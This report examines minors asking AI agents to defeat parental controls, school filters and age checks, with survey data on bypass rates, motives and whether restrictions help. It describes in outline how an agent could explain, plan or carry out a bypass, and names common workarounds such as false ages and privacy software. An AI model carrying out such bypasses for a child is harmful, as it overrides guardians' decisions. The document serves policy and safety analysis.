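# When Minors Ask AI Agents to Defeat Parental Controls, Filters and Screen-Time Limits

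## What changes when a child can ask an AI agent to remove a restriction?

Parental controls are settings on a device, app or account that let a guardian (a parent or another adult with legal responsibility for a young person) limit time, content, purchases or contacts, or monitor use. Schools use filters, which are software that blocks websites or whole kinds of content on a device or network. Minors (people under 18) have long tried to bypass these limits, meaning to get past them without the consent of whoever set them. Until recently, they relied on friends, videos, search engines or trial and error. An AI system can now do part of that work. It can explain how a limit operates, plan a bypass for a particular home and, if it has access to the device, attempt the change itself.

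A child's restrictions and the AI that might help remove them are often on the same device. Ofcom (2026), the UK communications regulator, reports that 65% of parents of children aged six months to two years say their child goes online, and that 56% of 10-year-olds own a smartphone. Chatbots, which are AI systems that only converse, have become almost as common. *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (Children of the Digital Age, 2026) reports on a later Ofcom survey of 2,004 UK children aged 8 to 17 and their parents, which found that 81% of the children who use the internet had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Just over half of those users used one for schoolwork, and 9% for company or someone to talk to.

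### The kinds of restriction and where they sit

| Kind | What it does | Where it usually sits |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | Caps daily use of a device or app, or locks it at certain hours | Device, app or account |
| Content filter | Blocks pages or media by category or keyword | Device, app, home network or school network |
| App approval | Holds a download or purchase until an adult agrees | Account |
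| Monitoring | Reports use to an adult, or lets an adult review it later | Device, account or school software |
| Limit inside an AI product | Turns a chatbot off, sets hours, removes features or changes its answers for younger users | AI account or the product itself |

Where a limit is set determines what it covers. A time limit on a tablet applies to that tablet, while one on a child's account can apply across the child's devices. A filter on the home network covers any device connected to it.

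Families tend to combine several parental controls. Chelsea Redeker, a mother of two in Virginia, describes doing this in *I gave my kids iPads with every safety setting turned on* (Redeker, 2026). Before she gave her children tablets, she set up child accounts, a limit of about 30 minutes, and a requirement that she approve any app they installed. Her daughter, then about seven, saw an ad for an "AI friend" inside a game and tapped download, which sent a request to Redeker's phone. The girl came upstairs to argue her case, and Redeker said no. Redeker still put the tablets away. She already found the controls too much work to supervise, but she made the decision because an ad in a game she had approved had made her daughter want to confide in an AI "friend". The approval step had also started a conversation between parent and child, which a successful bypass would have removed along with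 the restriction.

Limits inside AI products are newer and still fairly blunt. Education Week (2025) described how parents could turn off Google's Gemini chatbot or Microsoft's Copilot through linked family accounts, but had few ways to follow what a child discussed with Gemini. OpenAI lets a guardian link their account to a teenager's ChatGPT account, and its *Tips for talking to your teen about AI* suggests that families agree on quiet hours and on which features to limit, such as voice or image generation. The link depends on cooperation. According to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, the teenager has to accept the invitation, either side can end the link, and the guardian receives a safety notification only in limited situations.

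*Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (Driscoll, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls most parental controls on AI coarse because they govern whether, when and where a child may use it. The 24 parents interviewed wanted control over individual conversations, and most wanted an alert when a child raised a sensitive subject. Built-in limits can also fail. In October 2026, ABC News reported a watchdog group's finding that several protections in OpenAI's product for teenagers did not work as intended (*Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised*).

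Many guardians make their own rules. In *What Parents Can See* (2026), an analysis of Reddit posts about young people's use of AI companions, 39% of parenting posts discussed restriction and 37% discussed supervision, which mostly meant reading chat logs. One parent deleted an app from a daughter's phone. Another allowed a ten-year-old fifteen minutes a day on ChatGPT. Rules like these may not be enforced by software, so a child could break them without having to defeat a technical control.

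### Who set the limit

A blocked page looks much the same whether a parent or a school blocked it. Redeker's limits came from a guardian, who knows the child and can change the rule that evening. A school's limits come from an institution and apply only to the devices and networks it runs. They can differ sharply from a parent's. In September 2026 the Los Angeles school district surprised parents and the school board by announcing that software now blocked all generative AI tools on student laptops and tablets (Dale, 2026, *LAUSD students barred from AI use*). A Los Angeles parent who wants a child to practise with a chatbot can allow it on the family computer but not on the school's laptop.

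Even a single school filter combines several people's decisions. The US Children's Internet Protection Act requires schools that accept certain federal discounts to block at least obscene and harmful images. Districts go further, buying filters from companies that sort the web into categories and choosing which categories to block. They often don't know everything a category contains because the companies treat the lists as proprietary. The Markup's *Schools Were Just Supposed to Block Porn* (2024) examined records from 16 districts and found that the filters sometimes blocked pornography but far more often blocked games, social media and legitimate academic work. A pupil may therefore be blocked from a page that no teacher or parent ever decided was unsuitable.

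Platforms set limits of their own, such as minimum ages and separate versions for teenagers. Google gives teenagers a different version of Gemini from the adult one, based on the birth date they enter at sign-up. Laws now require companies to set some of these limits. Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required social media companies to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from holding accounts. In October 2026, New York passed a law that will forbid companies, from 2027, from letting their chatbots present themselves to minors as real people with emotions.

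Some teenagers treat a restriction differently depending on who imposed it. *From Phreaking to Sneaking* (Nansen, Sandberg and colleagues, 2026) reports on five focus groups with fifteen Australians aged 12 to 16, held just after the social media ban began. Most thought the ban unfair and ineffective, but several viewed their parents' rules differently. One girl had not attempted a face check because she did not know whether her parents would allow it. A 15-year-old boy reasoned that parents have more power than the government because they can take the device away. Fifteen volunteers cannot represent all Australian teenagers, but their remarks suggest that a minor who asks an AI system for help against "a block" may see the request as anything from defying a parent to getting around a company's formality.

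### From chatbot to agent: explaining, planning, carrying out

A chatbot produces text, and a person has to carry out whatever it recommends, but an AI agent can also run code, change settings or operate a browser itself. Given a goal, the agent takes a step and uses the result to choose the next one, repeating this until it reaches the goal, runs out of options or meets a rule that stops it. In a harmless example from his blog, the programmer Simon Willison asked an agent on his own computer to turn a web animation into a 15-second video, with some clicks along the way. Without being told how, the agent wrote a short script that opened the page in a browser and clicked on it, then delivered the video.

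Applied to a restriction, AI help can take the form of three acts. Take a twelve-year-old whose tablet locks at nine in the evening.

*Explaining* means telling the child how the restriction works: that an adult has set a schedule, that the device enforces it, and why a parent might want one. Device makers publish this kind of information for guardians, and parents need it when choosing a control. For a bare explanation, AI mostly adds convenience, and the gain over a good help page is small. Driscoll and colleagues point out that a chatbot can immediately answer a child's specific question, while using a forum would mean sorting through many public posts. They worry that this speed and specificity could make chatbots a child's default source of advice.

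*Planning* means working out a bypass for one household. The child describes the device, the rules and the adults' habits, and the system selects an approach to suit them. A video cannot be tailored to the family in this way, and a school friend mostly knows what worked in their own home. The system can also revise the plan each time the child reports a failure, so the child no longer needs the skill to work out what went wrong. An ordinary chatbot can do all of this, so whether a system is a chatbot or an agent is a poor guide to how much a given answer contributes to a bypass.

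*Carrying out* means that the agent makes the change on the device, so the child only has to say what they want. *Vibe Coding in K–12*, from the school technology leaders' association CoSN, describes a similar development among teachers. Staff describe a classroom tool in plain language, an AI system writes it, and the teacher may end up running software without understanding the code. Such software can look fine while exposing data or leaving access controls weak. A child who has an agent alter a family device would take on the same kind of risk and be less likely to notice the damage, which could be much more serious than a missed bedtime.

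Persistence matters most when the agent carries out the removal itself. A restriction that is merely tedious to defeat works partly because a child who tries and fails will often get bored and stop. An agent won't stop out of boredom, but it can use only the access that its user and the operating system grant, and a chatbot in a browser tab may have no access to the device's settings at all. How much an agent can carry out therefore depends heavily on the product and on how the adults have set up the device.

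An AI agent adds almost nothing where a restriction is so loose that a child needs little skill to get around it. Martina Meijer, who teaches fourth grade in Brooklyn, told The Hechinger Report that some of her pupils are on video sites within minutes of sitting down at a school laptop. *Schools are trying to block children from accessing dangerous content* (Mader, 2026) describes a California seven-year-old who played Minecraft and watched YouTube on his school laptop when he should have been working. Neither account involves AI, and the restrictions in both seem to have been loose. An agent would add most where an adult has set a limit carefully and the child would otherwise have to give up or find someone with the skill to remove it.

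BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026), a survey of 2,299 UK children aged 11 to 17 commissioned by the British government, asked users of one common kind of privacy software how they had set it up. Of these users, 37% had done it alone and 41% had help. Among those who had help, 53% got it from a parent or guardian and 31% from friends. A human helper can ask what the software is for, refuse, or tell the child's parents. When an agent replaces the helper, those checks disappear unless the company behind the agent has built in substitutes.

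### How much is known about minors doing this

Very little changes when a child can ask an AI agent to remove a restriction. Ofcom's headline figures count chatbot users, and BMG Research counted the children who had got past an age check, but the published results do not connect the two. BMG Research also asked where children had learned to get past age checks. Half said from friends their own age, 21% had worked it out themselves and 10% had learned from a parent or guardian. The published summary lists no AI system among the sources. From the Australian focus groups, Nansen and colleagues list online searches, social media feeds, conversations at school and general rumour as sources, but no AI assistant.

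Neither study mentions children asking AI for help, but this is weak evidence that they don't. Both studies dealt with age checks on websites and platforms, not a guardian's time limits or a school's filters. A child who asked a chatbot might well say afterwards that they had searched online or worked it out alone. Asking children directly about a technique could also teach it to those who had never used it. BMG Research worded some of its questions vaguely to avoid this, and a question about asking AI to defeat a parent's controls could likewise give children the idea.

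The most direct report comes from Lightspeed Systems, a company that sells filters to schools. It writes that students now use AI to try to get past them, and that these attempts have become faster and more sophisticated. The company is well placed to see such attempts, but it also benefits when schools believe the threat is rising. The practice probably exists, but the report doesn't establish how common it is.

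Driscoll and colleagues note that lawsuits against chatbot developers allege that these systems undermine parental authority and obstruct parents' efforts to manage what children do online. These allegations concern a chatbot's influence on a child more than any request to remove a restriction. Detailed public accounts of a minor having an agent carry out a bypass from start to finish are hard to find. The case for attending to the problem rests mainly on survey evidence that most minors online use chatbots and that many get around restrictions, and on what agents can already do for adults.

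### What any answer has to settle

A guardian who has forgotten a password, a school technician testing a filter and a twelve-year-old whose screen time has just run out can all type the same request. If the agent refuses it to stop the child, it also turns away the two adults.

An agent has strong reason to respect a bedtime lock that a parent chose for a particular child. It has much less reason to respect a school filter that blocks a suicide-prevention site because of how a vendor labelled it, though a pupil who needs that site may be better served by a helpline number or a trusted adult than by a way through the filter.

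An agent's effect on a parent's authority depends on the kind of help it gives. Explaining a time limit to a child leaves that authority intact, and may even help the child argue for a later bedtime. Planning a way past the limit weakens it, and carrying out the plan takes the decision away from the parent. The kind of help also affects how much the agent needs to know about who is asking. It can explain a restriction without knowing much about the person, but before removing one it needs good reason to think the person has the right to have it removed.

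## How often do children get round restrictions, and why?

How much an AI agent helps a child get round restrictions depends on how well children already manage without one. One place they look for advice is online video. Elgedawy, Bissahoyo and colleagues (2024), in *Security Advice for Parents and Children About Content Filtering and Circumvention*, examined what a family would find on YouTube and TikTok. They wrote 33 searches about filtering, monitoring and bypassing, 17 from a parent's point of view and 16 from a child's, and ran each on both platforms. They ran the main searches in March 2023, using new accounts with stated ages of 40 and 17. Working in pairs, they watched the results for each search from the top until eight videos in a row were irrelevant or added nothing new.

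The researchers watched 839 videos, of which 399 dealt with the subject. They judged that 200 of these were for parents and 199 for children. The even split reflects the choice of searches, so it doesn't measure how much of each kind the platforms hold. The median children's video had about 50,000 views, compared with fewer than 6,000 for the median parents' video. Some people who watched the children's videos were presumably adults, and many people watch such a video without trying what it shows.

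Elgedawy and colleagues rated a video accurate if its information was correct and up to date, and actionable if it gave explicit steps. Children's videos were more often actionable than parents' videos (92% against 71%) but less often accurate (77% against 91%). They considered this combination more dangerous, because a child can follow wrong steps and end up with a new problem.

The children's videos also gave viewers little reason to hesitate. Thirty-six of the parents' videos discussed the ethics of filtering and monitoring, and they split fairly evenly between supporting parents, favoring the child's privacy and calling the matter complicated. Only three of the children's videos discussed the ethics, and all three took the child's side. None explained why a parent might filter the web or what could go wrong after a bypass.

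### Age checks and the Australian rule

Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s is unusually well documented because the regulator surveyed families before and after it took effect in December 2025. Newswav's *Australia warns social media platforms of ‘major gaps’ in enforcing under-16 ban* reports a maximum fine of A$49.5 million for companies that fail to comply. Children who keep an account and their parents face no penalty. The ban applies to accounts, so children can still watch a good deal on some platforms without logging in.

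The young Australians in Nansen and colleagues' focus groups described three ways they got round restrictions: they gave false details or borrowed someone else's, moved between accounts or devices, and altered the image that a face check received. They also knew of more technical options, including privacy software, but had not needed them because something easier had worked. Several had not needed to do anything. One 15-year-old had his real age on TikTok and kept his account anyway, and a 13-year-old whose Snapchat account was locked logged in again about a week later. Some were already familiar with giving a false age because of the older minimum age of 13.

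The participants were urban and middle-class, and they spoke in front of other teenagers, which may have encouraged them to tell the funnier stories. But official figures also indicate that the restrictions were easy to get round. *Early days, early insights* (2026), from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 shortly before the law took effect and again about three months afterwards. The share with an account on at least one restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. The share who had used such a platform in the previous four weeks, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%.

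The regulator asked the children who still had accounts how that had come about. They could give more than one reason, and these were the most common:

| Reason for still having an account | Share of account holders |
|---|---|
| The platform had not yet asked them to verify their age | 50.2% |
| The account listed an age of 16 or above | 37.1% |
| The platform's check got their age wrong | 18.2% |
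| They got past the check by some other method | 12.0% |
| A parent helped them | 10.9% |
| They opened a new account after losing one | 8.5% |
| They used privacy software | 7.4% |

The most common explanation involves no bypass. A child who was never asked their age has not evaded anything, and a child whose age a platform misjudged may not have tried to mislead it. Headlines about children "defeating" the ban therefore overstate how often that happened.

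An earlier compliance report, eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), covers what the companies did. Platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025, and by March they had stopped more than 300,000 others from signing in. These are counts of accounts, many of which were idle or belonged to a child who had several. The regulator also surveyed 898 parents of children aged 8 to 15. Among children who had held an account on Instagram, Snapchat or TikTok before the law, about seven in ten still had it. The most common explanation was again that the platform had not yet asked for the child's age. The regulator found that some platforms let children repeat the same age check until they got the result they wanted, and it opened investigations into five platforms.

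Commercial data from June suggest little had changed by then. AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026) reports a survey by the data company Pureprofile in which 78% of under-16s were still using social media. Only 31% had ever had a face scan, and nearly half of those said they had passed as older than 16. The regulator's survey deserves more weight because it questioned the same children twice.

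In the UK, BMG Research found that 39% of children aged 11 to 17 had got past an age check at least once, and another 14% had tried and failed. The share who had succeeded rose from 28% at ages 11 and 12 to 43% from 13 upwards. These figures include the weakest checks, such as ticking a box. Of those who had succeeded, 63% had pretended to be someone else and 27% had used software or settings that disguised their location. Most users of each method found it easy (71% for pretending and 64% for disguising location). Of all the children surveyed, 53% had at some point picked a website, app or game because it had no age check or an easy one.

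Rising use of privacy apps is poor evidence that more children are getting round restrictions. BMG Research cites Ofcom figures showing that daily users of these apps in the UK doubled to about 1.5 million after stricter age checks began in July 2025, then fell to 900,000 by November. Nobody could tell how many of these users were children and how many were adults who did not want to show a website their identity documents.

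### Controls at home, and what parents know

The best figure on parental controls comes from a 2026 survey by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator, which questioned more than 4,000 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents. Turner, in *Children Easily Bypassing Parental Controls, ICO Finds*, reports that 91% of parents used controls or monitoring tools and that 41% of children had tried to get round them. Of those children, 49% found it easy, which is about one in five of all the children surveyed.

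The 41% figure covers children who tried to get round restrictions, whether or not they succeeded, and it combines different kinds of restriction. Turner applies it to parental controls and monitoring, while MLex's *Over half of children would bypass age checks* (2026) applies it to monitoring tools alone. A bedtime lock and a report of visited websites take different methods to bypass, and children may feel differently about each, so the survey can't show how often they defeat either one.

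The ICO also commissioned in-depth interviews with 30 children and their parents. According to Turner, most of the parents found controls hard to maintain as their children grew older and discovered new ways around them, and many felt resigned.

Parents often don't know when a bypass has worked. BMG Research compared the answers of parents and children from the same families and found that 14% of parents were unaware that their child had got past an age check. Since 39% of children had done so, more than a third of those who succeeded had a parent who didn't know. Parents of 16- and 17-year-olds were the most likely to be unaware, at 18%, compared with 8% of parents of 11- and 12-year-olds.

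Australian parents seem to have become less aware of their children's social media use after the law took effect. Among parents whose child had used social media in the previous four weeks, the share who were unaware of it rose from 23.3% to 33.3%. eSafety found this change only among parents of girls and parents of children aged 10 to 12. Those children may have begun to hide their use, but it is equally possible that their parents assumed the law had dealt with the matter and stopped asking.

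In the ICO survey, 31% of parents said they had helped a child get past an age limit. Of their children, 64% said they would find a way past an age check if they wanted a service, compared with 52% of all children. BMG Research asked children about parental help, and only 4% said a parent had actively helped them past a check. The two surveys also covered different ages. A parent who entered an older birth date years ago may remember it as help, but the child may never have known about it.

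In *How to Hack Your Screen Time*, Cox, Sekyere and colleagues at Tufts University listed the controls that Apple and Google offer for phones, then searched for ways past them on social media and the web, by asking AI language models, and through their own review. They collected 21 bypasses for Apple devices and 15 for Family Link, Google's system for supervising a child's account. They had confirmed one of each in initial testing, and some of the other 34 may yet prove to work. For now, the total is better evidence of how much advice is circulating than of how weak the controls are, though a child needs only one working bypass.

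### Why they do it

Children's reasons range from wanting another game to needing to reach someone safely, and researchers have measured some of them much better than others.

The most common motive in the video study was to reach more of the internet, with Elgedawy and colleagues counting 92 videos that offered access to whatever web pages a child wanted. Another 27 were about getting onto a network without permission, 17 about beating time limits, 14 about strict parents and 11 about getting more social media. These are the motives that video makers expected to attract viewers. The researchers included several of these aims in their searches, which will have raised some of the counts.

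*More time* is probably the first motive a parent would think of, but nearly all the evidence on it comes from those 17 videos, because the large British and Australian studies covered age limits instead.

*Friends* are an easier motive to trace. BMG Research asked children who had pretended to be someone else what they were trying to access the last time they did it. Social media platforms for which they were too young came first, at 41%, followed by online games or gaming communities at 34% and chat or messaging apps at 30%. Other children already use most of these. A 12-year-old girl in Nansen and colleagues' groups thought a ban would work if it applied to everyone, because then nobody would be left out. In the Australian survey, the share of children who agreed that those without social media were missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3% in three months, which may be a sign of such a shift.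 A single family's rule can't change what the rest of the class is doing, so this motive is probably stronger when a parent sets the limit than when platforms enforce a law well.

*Blocked schoolwork* certainly occurs, since school filters often catch legitimate pages, but it is hard to estimate what share of workarounds it explains. BMG Research found that 27% of young users of privacy software wanted it for particular websites, apps or games, and 40% of that group said their school or home network had blocked what they wanted. That is roughly 3% of all children aged 11 to 17, and it will include some who wanted a game as well as some who wanted a reference page.

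Among children who had used location-changing software or settings to pass an age check, 23% were looking for educational or informational material the last time they did it, compared with 6% of those who had pretended to be someone else. The children who changed their location were also more likely to have been looking for adult content (35% against 20%). When a child asks an AI system for a technical workaround, the choice of method is therefore weak evidence of what the child wants it for.

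Young users' most common reason for having privacy software was *privacy*, at 30%. When BMG Research asked what online privacy meant, children most often chose keeping personal information hidden and keeping accounts safe from hackers (40% each), and about a third chose stopping strangers from contacting them. Some teenagers also want privacy from their parents, and Elgedawy and colleagues cite earlier research in which teenagers generally disliked being monitored. But a child who asks how to keep something private may well be thinking of strangers or hackers.

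*Curiosity* is evident in how children talk about bypassing restrictions. Nansen and colleagues' participants often laughed as they described testing a face check to see what it would accept. The researchers compare them to the "phone phreaks" who explored telephone networks from the 1960s onwards, partly for free calls and partly for the fun of learning how the system worked. The researchers saw little organised protest in the children's behaviour. Most of the children wanted their accounts back and enjoyed working out how to get them.

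*Danger at home* is the most serious motive and the one with the least data. Elgedawy and colleagues note that, in extreme cases, some children seek ways round restrictions to escape an abusive home. A parent can use the controls on a phone to cut a child off from help. None of the surveys measured this motive, and their designs would have hidden it. Except with some 16- and 17-year-olds, BMG Research questioned a parent first, and the parent then handed the device to the child. The Australian regulator recruited each child along with a parent, and the focus groups required a parent's consent. A child afraid of the adult who controls the device would be among the least likely to take part or answer candidly, so the surveys provide no evidence that such cases are rare.

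### What the findings suggest about AI

None of these studies compared children who had an AI system's help with children who had none, so we can only infer how much difference that help makes. Many age checks already seem so easy to get past that an agent would add little. Most British children who had got past one found it easy with the means they already had. An agent also can't do much for a child whose platform never asked for an age, or for one who has been giving a false birth date since primary school.

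An agent could make a larger difference for the children who now struggle. They include the 14% in the UK who had tried to pass an age check and failed, and the half of those trying to get round parental controls who did not call it easy. Younger children may have the most to gain because they succeed less often than teenagers, although some of that gap must reflect how much they want to get through. An agent would also help children tell which advice works, which those who rely on videos have to find out by trial and error.

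There are reasons to be cautious about this. AI systems can be wrong. Cox and colleagues used them among other sources to compile a list of 36 bypasses, and had so far confirmed only two. Australia's regulator found no significant change in how often children used AI chatbots and companions after the law began. It asked how often children used them, not why, so a few could have asked AI for a way back in without affecting the result, although most would not have needed to.

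eSafety suggests that technical workarounds were rare in Australia because keeping an account took so little effort. That could change if platforms begin checking every user properly, because there would be fewer easy ways through and more children would need skill or help. Some would give up instead. When BMG Research asked children who had got past a check what would make them less likely to do it again, 44% chose checks that were harder to beat and 39% chose having their parents notified. An agent that bypasses checks on request would make harder checks less of a deterrent, because the child would no longer have to do the difficult part.

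## Do the restrictions help, and what do they cost?

The harm an AI agent does by removing a parental control depends partly on how much good the control was doing. Researchers have looked for benefits in several areas and found small ones or none. Most of this research compares families that use controls with families that don't, which is weak evidence of what controls achieve because parents often restrict a child in response to how the child already behaves.

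Reviewers who searched five research databases in March 2021 found 30 studies published since 2010 on the outcomes of using parental controls. Seventeen found some benefit, such as less exposure to sexual content or less cyberbullying, and 12 found no change. Six found that controls kept children from useful activities, and eight found harms such as family conflict. Some studies fell into more than one group. The benefits were generally small. This tally also gives a few interviews the same weight as a survey of thousands, so studies of particular outcomes are more informative.

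### Exposure to sexual material

Filters exist largely to block pornography, so whether children still see it is a fair test of them. *Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material* (Przybylski and Nash, 2018) first uses a 2010 survey of families in 25 countries, most of them in the EU. Parents said whether they used a filter, and their children, aged 11 to 16, privately recorded whether they had seen sexual images in the past year. Among children without a filter at home, 23% had seen such images, compared with 16% of those with one.

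Przybylski and Nash used that gap to calculate how many households would have to use a filter for one child to avoid seeing sexual images that year, borrowing a measure that doctors use to judge treatments. Dividing one by the difference in risk (about 0.067 before rounding) gives 15 households. The researchers considered a filter worthwhile if it needed fewer than ten.

| Images seen in the past year | Without a filter | With a filter | Households per child spared | Households per child spared if the filter were perfect |
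|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 17% | 12% | 17 | 6 |
| Intimate body parts | 12% | 8% | 26 | 8 |
| People having sex | 13% | 9% | 24 | 8 |
| Violent sex | 4% | 2% | 77 | 27 |
| Any of these | 23% | 16% | 15 | 4 |

The figures for a perfect filter are one divided by the share of unfiltered children who had seen the images. The ten-household standard is too strict for rare material. So few children had seen violent sexual images that even a perfect filter would have to be installed in 27 households to spare one child. Children in filtered homes were about 29% less likely to have seen any sexual images, and many parents would be glad to get that reduction from a free setting.

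Age probably accounts for a good part of that difference, though. Parents of 11-year-olds used filters about twice as often as parents of 16-year-olds (29% against 15%), and 11-year-olds were much less likely to have seen sexual images (7.5% against 35%). If every age group were the same size and filters had no effect, those two patterns would still produce about three of the seven percentage points between filtered and unfiltered homes.

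Przybylski and Nash then ran a stricter test. They published their analysis plan in advance and surveyed 1,004 British 14- and 15-year-olds and a caregiver for each. About 39% of the adolescents had seen sexual images in the past six months, whether or not their parents used a filter. The only clear difference was that 14% of those in filtered homes had seen violent pornography, compared with 7% of the others. Filters are unlikely to have caused this difference, since some parents may have turned one on after finding out what their child had watched.

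One survey cannot show conclusively that filters are ineffective, though the researchers said this one did. The survey covered only two years of adolescence, relied on parents to know whether they had a filter, and did not compare the same people before and after they got one.

Przybylski and Nash's earlier paper, *Internet Filtering Technology and Aversive Online Experiences in Adolescents* (2017), covered unpleasant experiences more broadly, using 2015 interviews with 515 British adolescents aged 12 to 15 and their caregivers. About one adolescent in seven had been through at least one of the seven bad experiences studied in the past year, and filters on the home connection made no detectable difference. Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, favoured "no effect" over "filters help" by between 1.4 to 1 (almost uninformative) and 12 to 1 (fairly strong).

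That test was hard for filters to pass. The seven experiences included impersonation, misuse of a password and being cheated out of money, which content filters do little to prevent. Only 2% of the adolescents, about ten people, had seen something sexual that made them uncomfortable. With so few cases, the test could easily have missed a benefit from filters.

Bypassing does not seem to explain these results. Przybylski and Nash expected filters to help less when adolescents knew how to turn them off, but found no sign of this. Fewer than one in ten said they knew how, so bypassing is unlikely to have cancelled out a large benefit. Adolescents could also go online away from home, where the household's filter did not apply. An agent that defeats a home filter may therefore remove less protection than the parent imagines, at least for a teenager with other ways to get online.

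### Sleep and time online

Parents have good reason to worry about screens and sleep. Richardson, Magson and colleagues (2021), in *A longitudinal investigation of sleep and technology use in early adolescence*, followed 528 children from an average age of 11 to 13, questioning them and a parent (nearly always the mother) once a year. Children who spent more time on technology went on to sleep less and be sleepier during the day. Children who slept less or preferred the evening also went on to use technology more.

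In the researchers' three years of data, children's sleep and technology use predicted how much control their parents later reported, but parental control did not predict children's sleep or time on technology the following year. In The University of Western Australia's *Can parents control their teens' technology use to protect their sleep?* (2021), Cele Richardson suggests that parents feel more in control of a child who sleeps well and uses devices less, and that control gets harder as use rises. She also suggests that some night owls use technology to pass the time until they feel ready to sleep. Taking the tablet away from a child like that would not necessarily make them fall asleep earlier.

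The parents in this study reported how much control they felt they had, which is different from using a tablet that locks at a set time. Research on specific bedtime rules is a little more encouraging. Mammeri, Riontino and colleagues (2025) surveyed 329 adolescents aged 13 to 15 for *Influence of parental rules about screen electronic device use in the evening* and found longer sleep only under the strictest rules, which banned phones from the bedroom and any phone use in the evening. This was a correlation at one point in time, and families with strict phone rules may also have had earlier bedtimes, which could explain the longer sleep.

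van den Eijnden, Geurts and colleagues (2021), in *Social Media Use and Adolescents' Sleep*, surveyed 2,021 secondary school students twice. Strict rules about the hour before sleep seemed to protect bedtimes and sleep quality, but only among students who were less engaged with social media. The heavy users, who presumably worried their parents most, got no such protection.

Whether a child keeps to a rule also seems to matter. In another one-off survey, adolescents whose parents had set a technology rule went to bed earlier even if they sometimes broke it, but only those who always kept to it slept longer. If keeping to the rule caused the longer sleep, a child who bypassed it would lose some sleep. It is equally possible that children who always follow rules sleep longer for other reasons.

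### Compulsive social media use

Meta and the University of Chicago surveyed 1,000 teenagers and their parents for a study called Project MYST, which came up in early 2026 at a Los Angeles trial over whether social media companies had designed addictive products. According to The American Bazaar, the survey found that parental and household factors had "little association" with how attentive teenagers said they were to their own social media use, whether the parents or the teenagers reported the supervision. Teenagers who had been through stressful events were more likely to have trouble moderating their use.

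The American Bazaar took this to mean that time limits and household rules make little difference to compulsive use. But the findings it quotes concern only how teenagers judged their own habits, and don't show whether time limits reduced the hours anyone spent online. Meta's lawyers argued that the survey asked whether teenagers felt they used social media too much, and did not measure addiction.

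Meta had not published the survey at the time of the trial, so outsiders could not check what counted as supervision. Still, Meta had little reason to exaggerate a result that makes parental controls look weak, since it offers such controls itself. The plaintiff's lawyer used the survey to argue that companies, not parents, should answer for the harm. The jury found Meta and YouTube liable in March (NYU Center for Cybersecurity, *EVIDENCE FROM CCS RESEARCH CENTER IMPACTS LANDMARK RULING*, 2026), but the verdict concerned the products' design and did not settle how well parental controls work.

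### Why cause is hard to establish

When worried parents restrict more, restrictions look worse than they are. Suppose a mother finds her son awake with his phone at two in the morning and sets a strict lock the next day. A survey a month later records that he is tired and has a lock. The girl next door falls asleep at nine and has no lock because nobody saw a need for one. A researcher who compared the two would conclude that locks are bad for sleep, even though the boy was sleeping badly before he had one.

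Studies can also make controls look more effective than they are. Parents who want to be more involved in what their children do online are more likely to use controls, and so are parents with better digital skills. Their children may do well because of that involvement, with the software adding little. Evidence from schools has a similar problem. At one Australian boys' school, pupils saw much less pornography after the school introduced control software, but the school had also begun teaching media literacy and punishing pupils who viewed pornography on its network.

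Following the same children over time, as Richardson and colleagues did, helps to show which change came first, but it can't rule out something else that affects both, such as a divorce or a new school. A randomised trial would do better. Researchers could offer a filter to half of a group of willing families now and to the other half six months later, and compare the children before the second half gets it. Przybylski and Nash called for such trials in both their papers.

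Even a trial would have to separate the effect of giving families a control from the effect of the control while it is working. The first includes all the times when children get round the control or parents give up on it, but a parent may care more about the second. So many children try to get round controls that the two effects could differ a good deal, and an agent that made bypassing easy would widen the difference.

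Companies whose agents refuse these requests can't yet cite good evidence that the average parental control prevents much harm. But a weak average effect doesn't show that a particular child's limit is pointless. A parent who set a bedtime lock after a month of bad nights, for example, knows something about that child that no survey measured.

### What restrictions cost

School filters block too much partly because they sort the web into categories. According to The Markup's *Frustrated by School Web Filters, One Teenager Created His Own*, some filters also block any page that contains certain words, whatever the context, so a pupil can be kept from a health page because it uses the medical word for a body part. Both methods sometimes block sex education and LGBTQ resources.

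This overblocking does the most damage to young people who have nobody to ask. Przybylski and Nash cite research showing that LGBTQ adolescents rely particularly on the internet for information about health and relationships. They also worry that pupils who notice a filter will stop searching for sensitive subjects. Neither of their studies could measure these losses, and few others have tried. If a survey records only the harmful pages a child reached, a filter that blocks far too much will look like a success.

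Restrictions may also keep children from developing internet skills. A Russian survey found that children whose parents used controls knew less about the internet and about staying safe on it, though those parents may have chosen controls because their children were inexperienced. Aahil Valliani, the teenager in The Markup's story, points out that a school's controls end the day a pupil graduates, and argues that children should practise making choices while adults are still nearby.

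Monitoring reduces children's privacy, and how much depends on what the software stores. The Markup reports that the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California demanded that the Fresno school district stop using Gaggle, a product that tracks pupils' internet use and looks for signs of distress, because the group's lawyers considered it intrusive surveillance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made similar accusations about another product after obtaining records from ten districts. A filter can work with much less information. Valliani's own filter, Safe Kids, stores only the categories of site a pupil visits, not addresses or search terms.

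Controls can also damage trust. In several interview studies and analyses of app reviews, both parents and children worried that controls would cause arguments and invade the child's privacy. Children who reviewed control apps were more positive when an app let them manage their own use or improved their relationship with their parents. People who post reviews tend to have strong feelings, so these accounts show what can go wrong but not how often.

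The most obvious burden on parents is time. Parent Zone's *Are online safety tools giving us false hope?* tested eight popular services, including YouTube, TikTok and WhatsApp, and found that turning on every safety tool took an average of 79 minutes per service, or more than ten hours for a family that used all eight. Nearly three in ten of the tools had changed within the past year, so parents would soon have to redo some of the work. A bypass can also undo the setup in a few minutes. Few parents would want every tool, but the time required helps explain why so many in the UK privacy regulator's interviews felt resigned.

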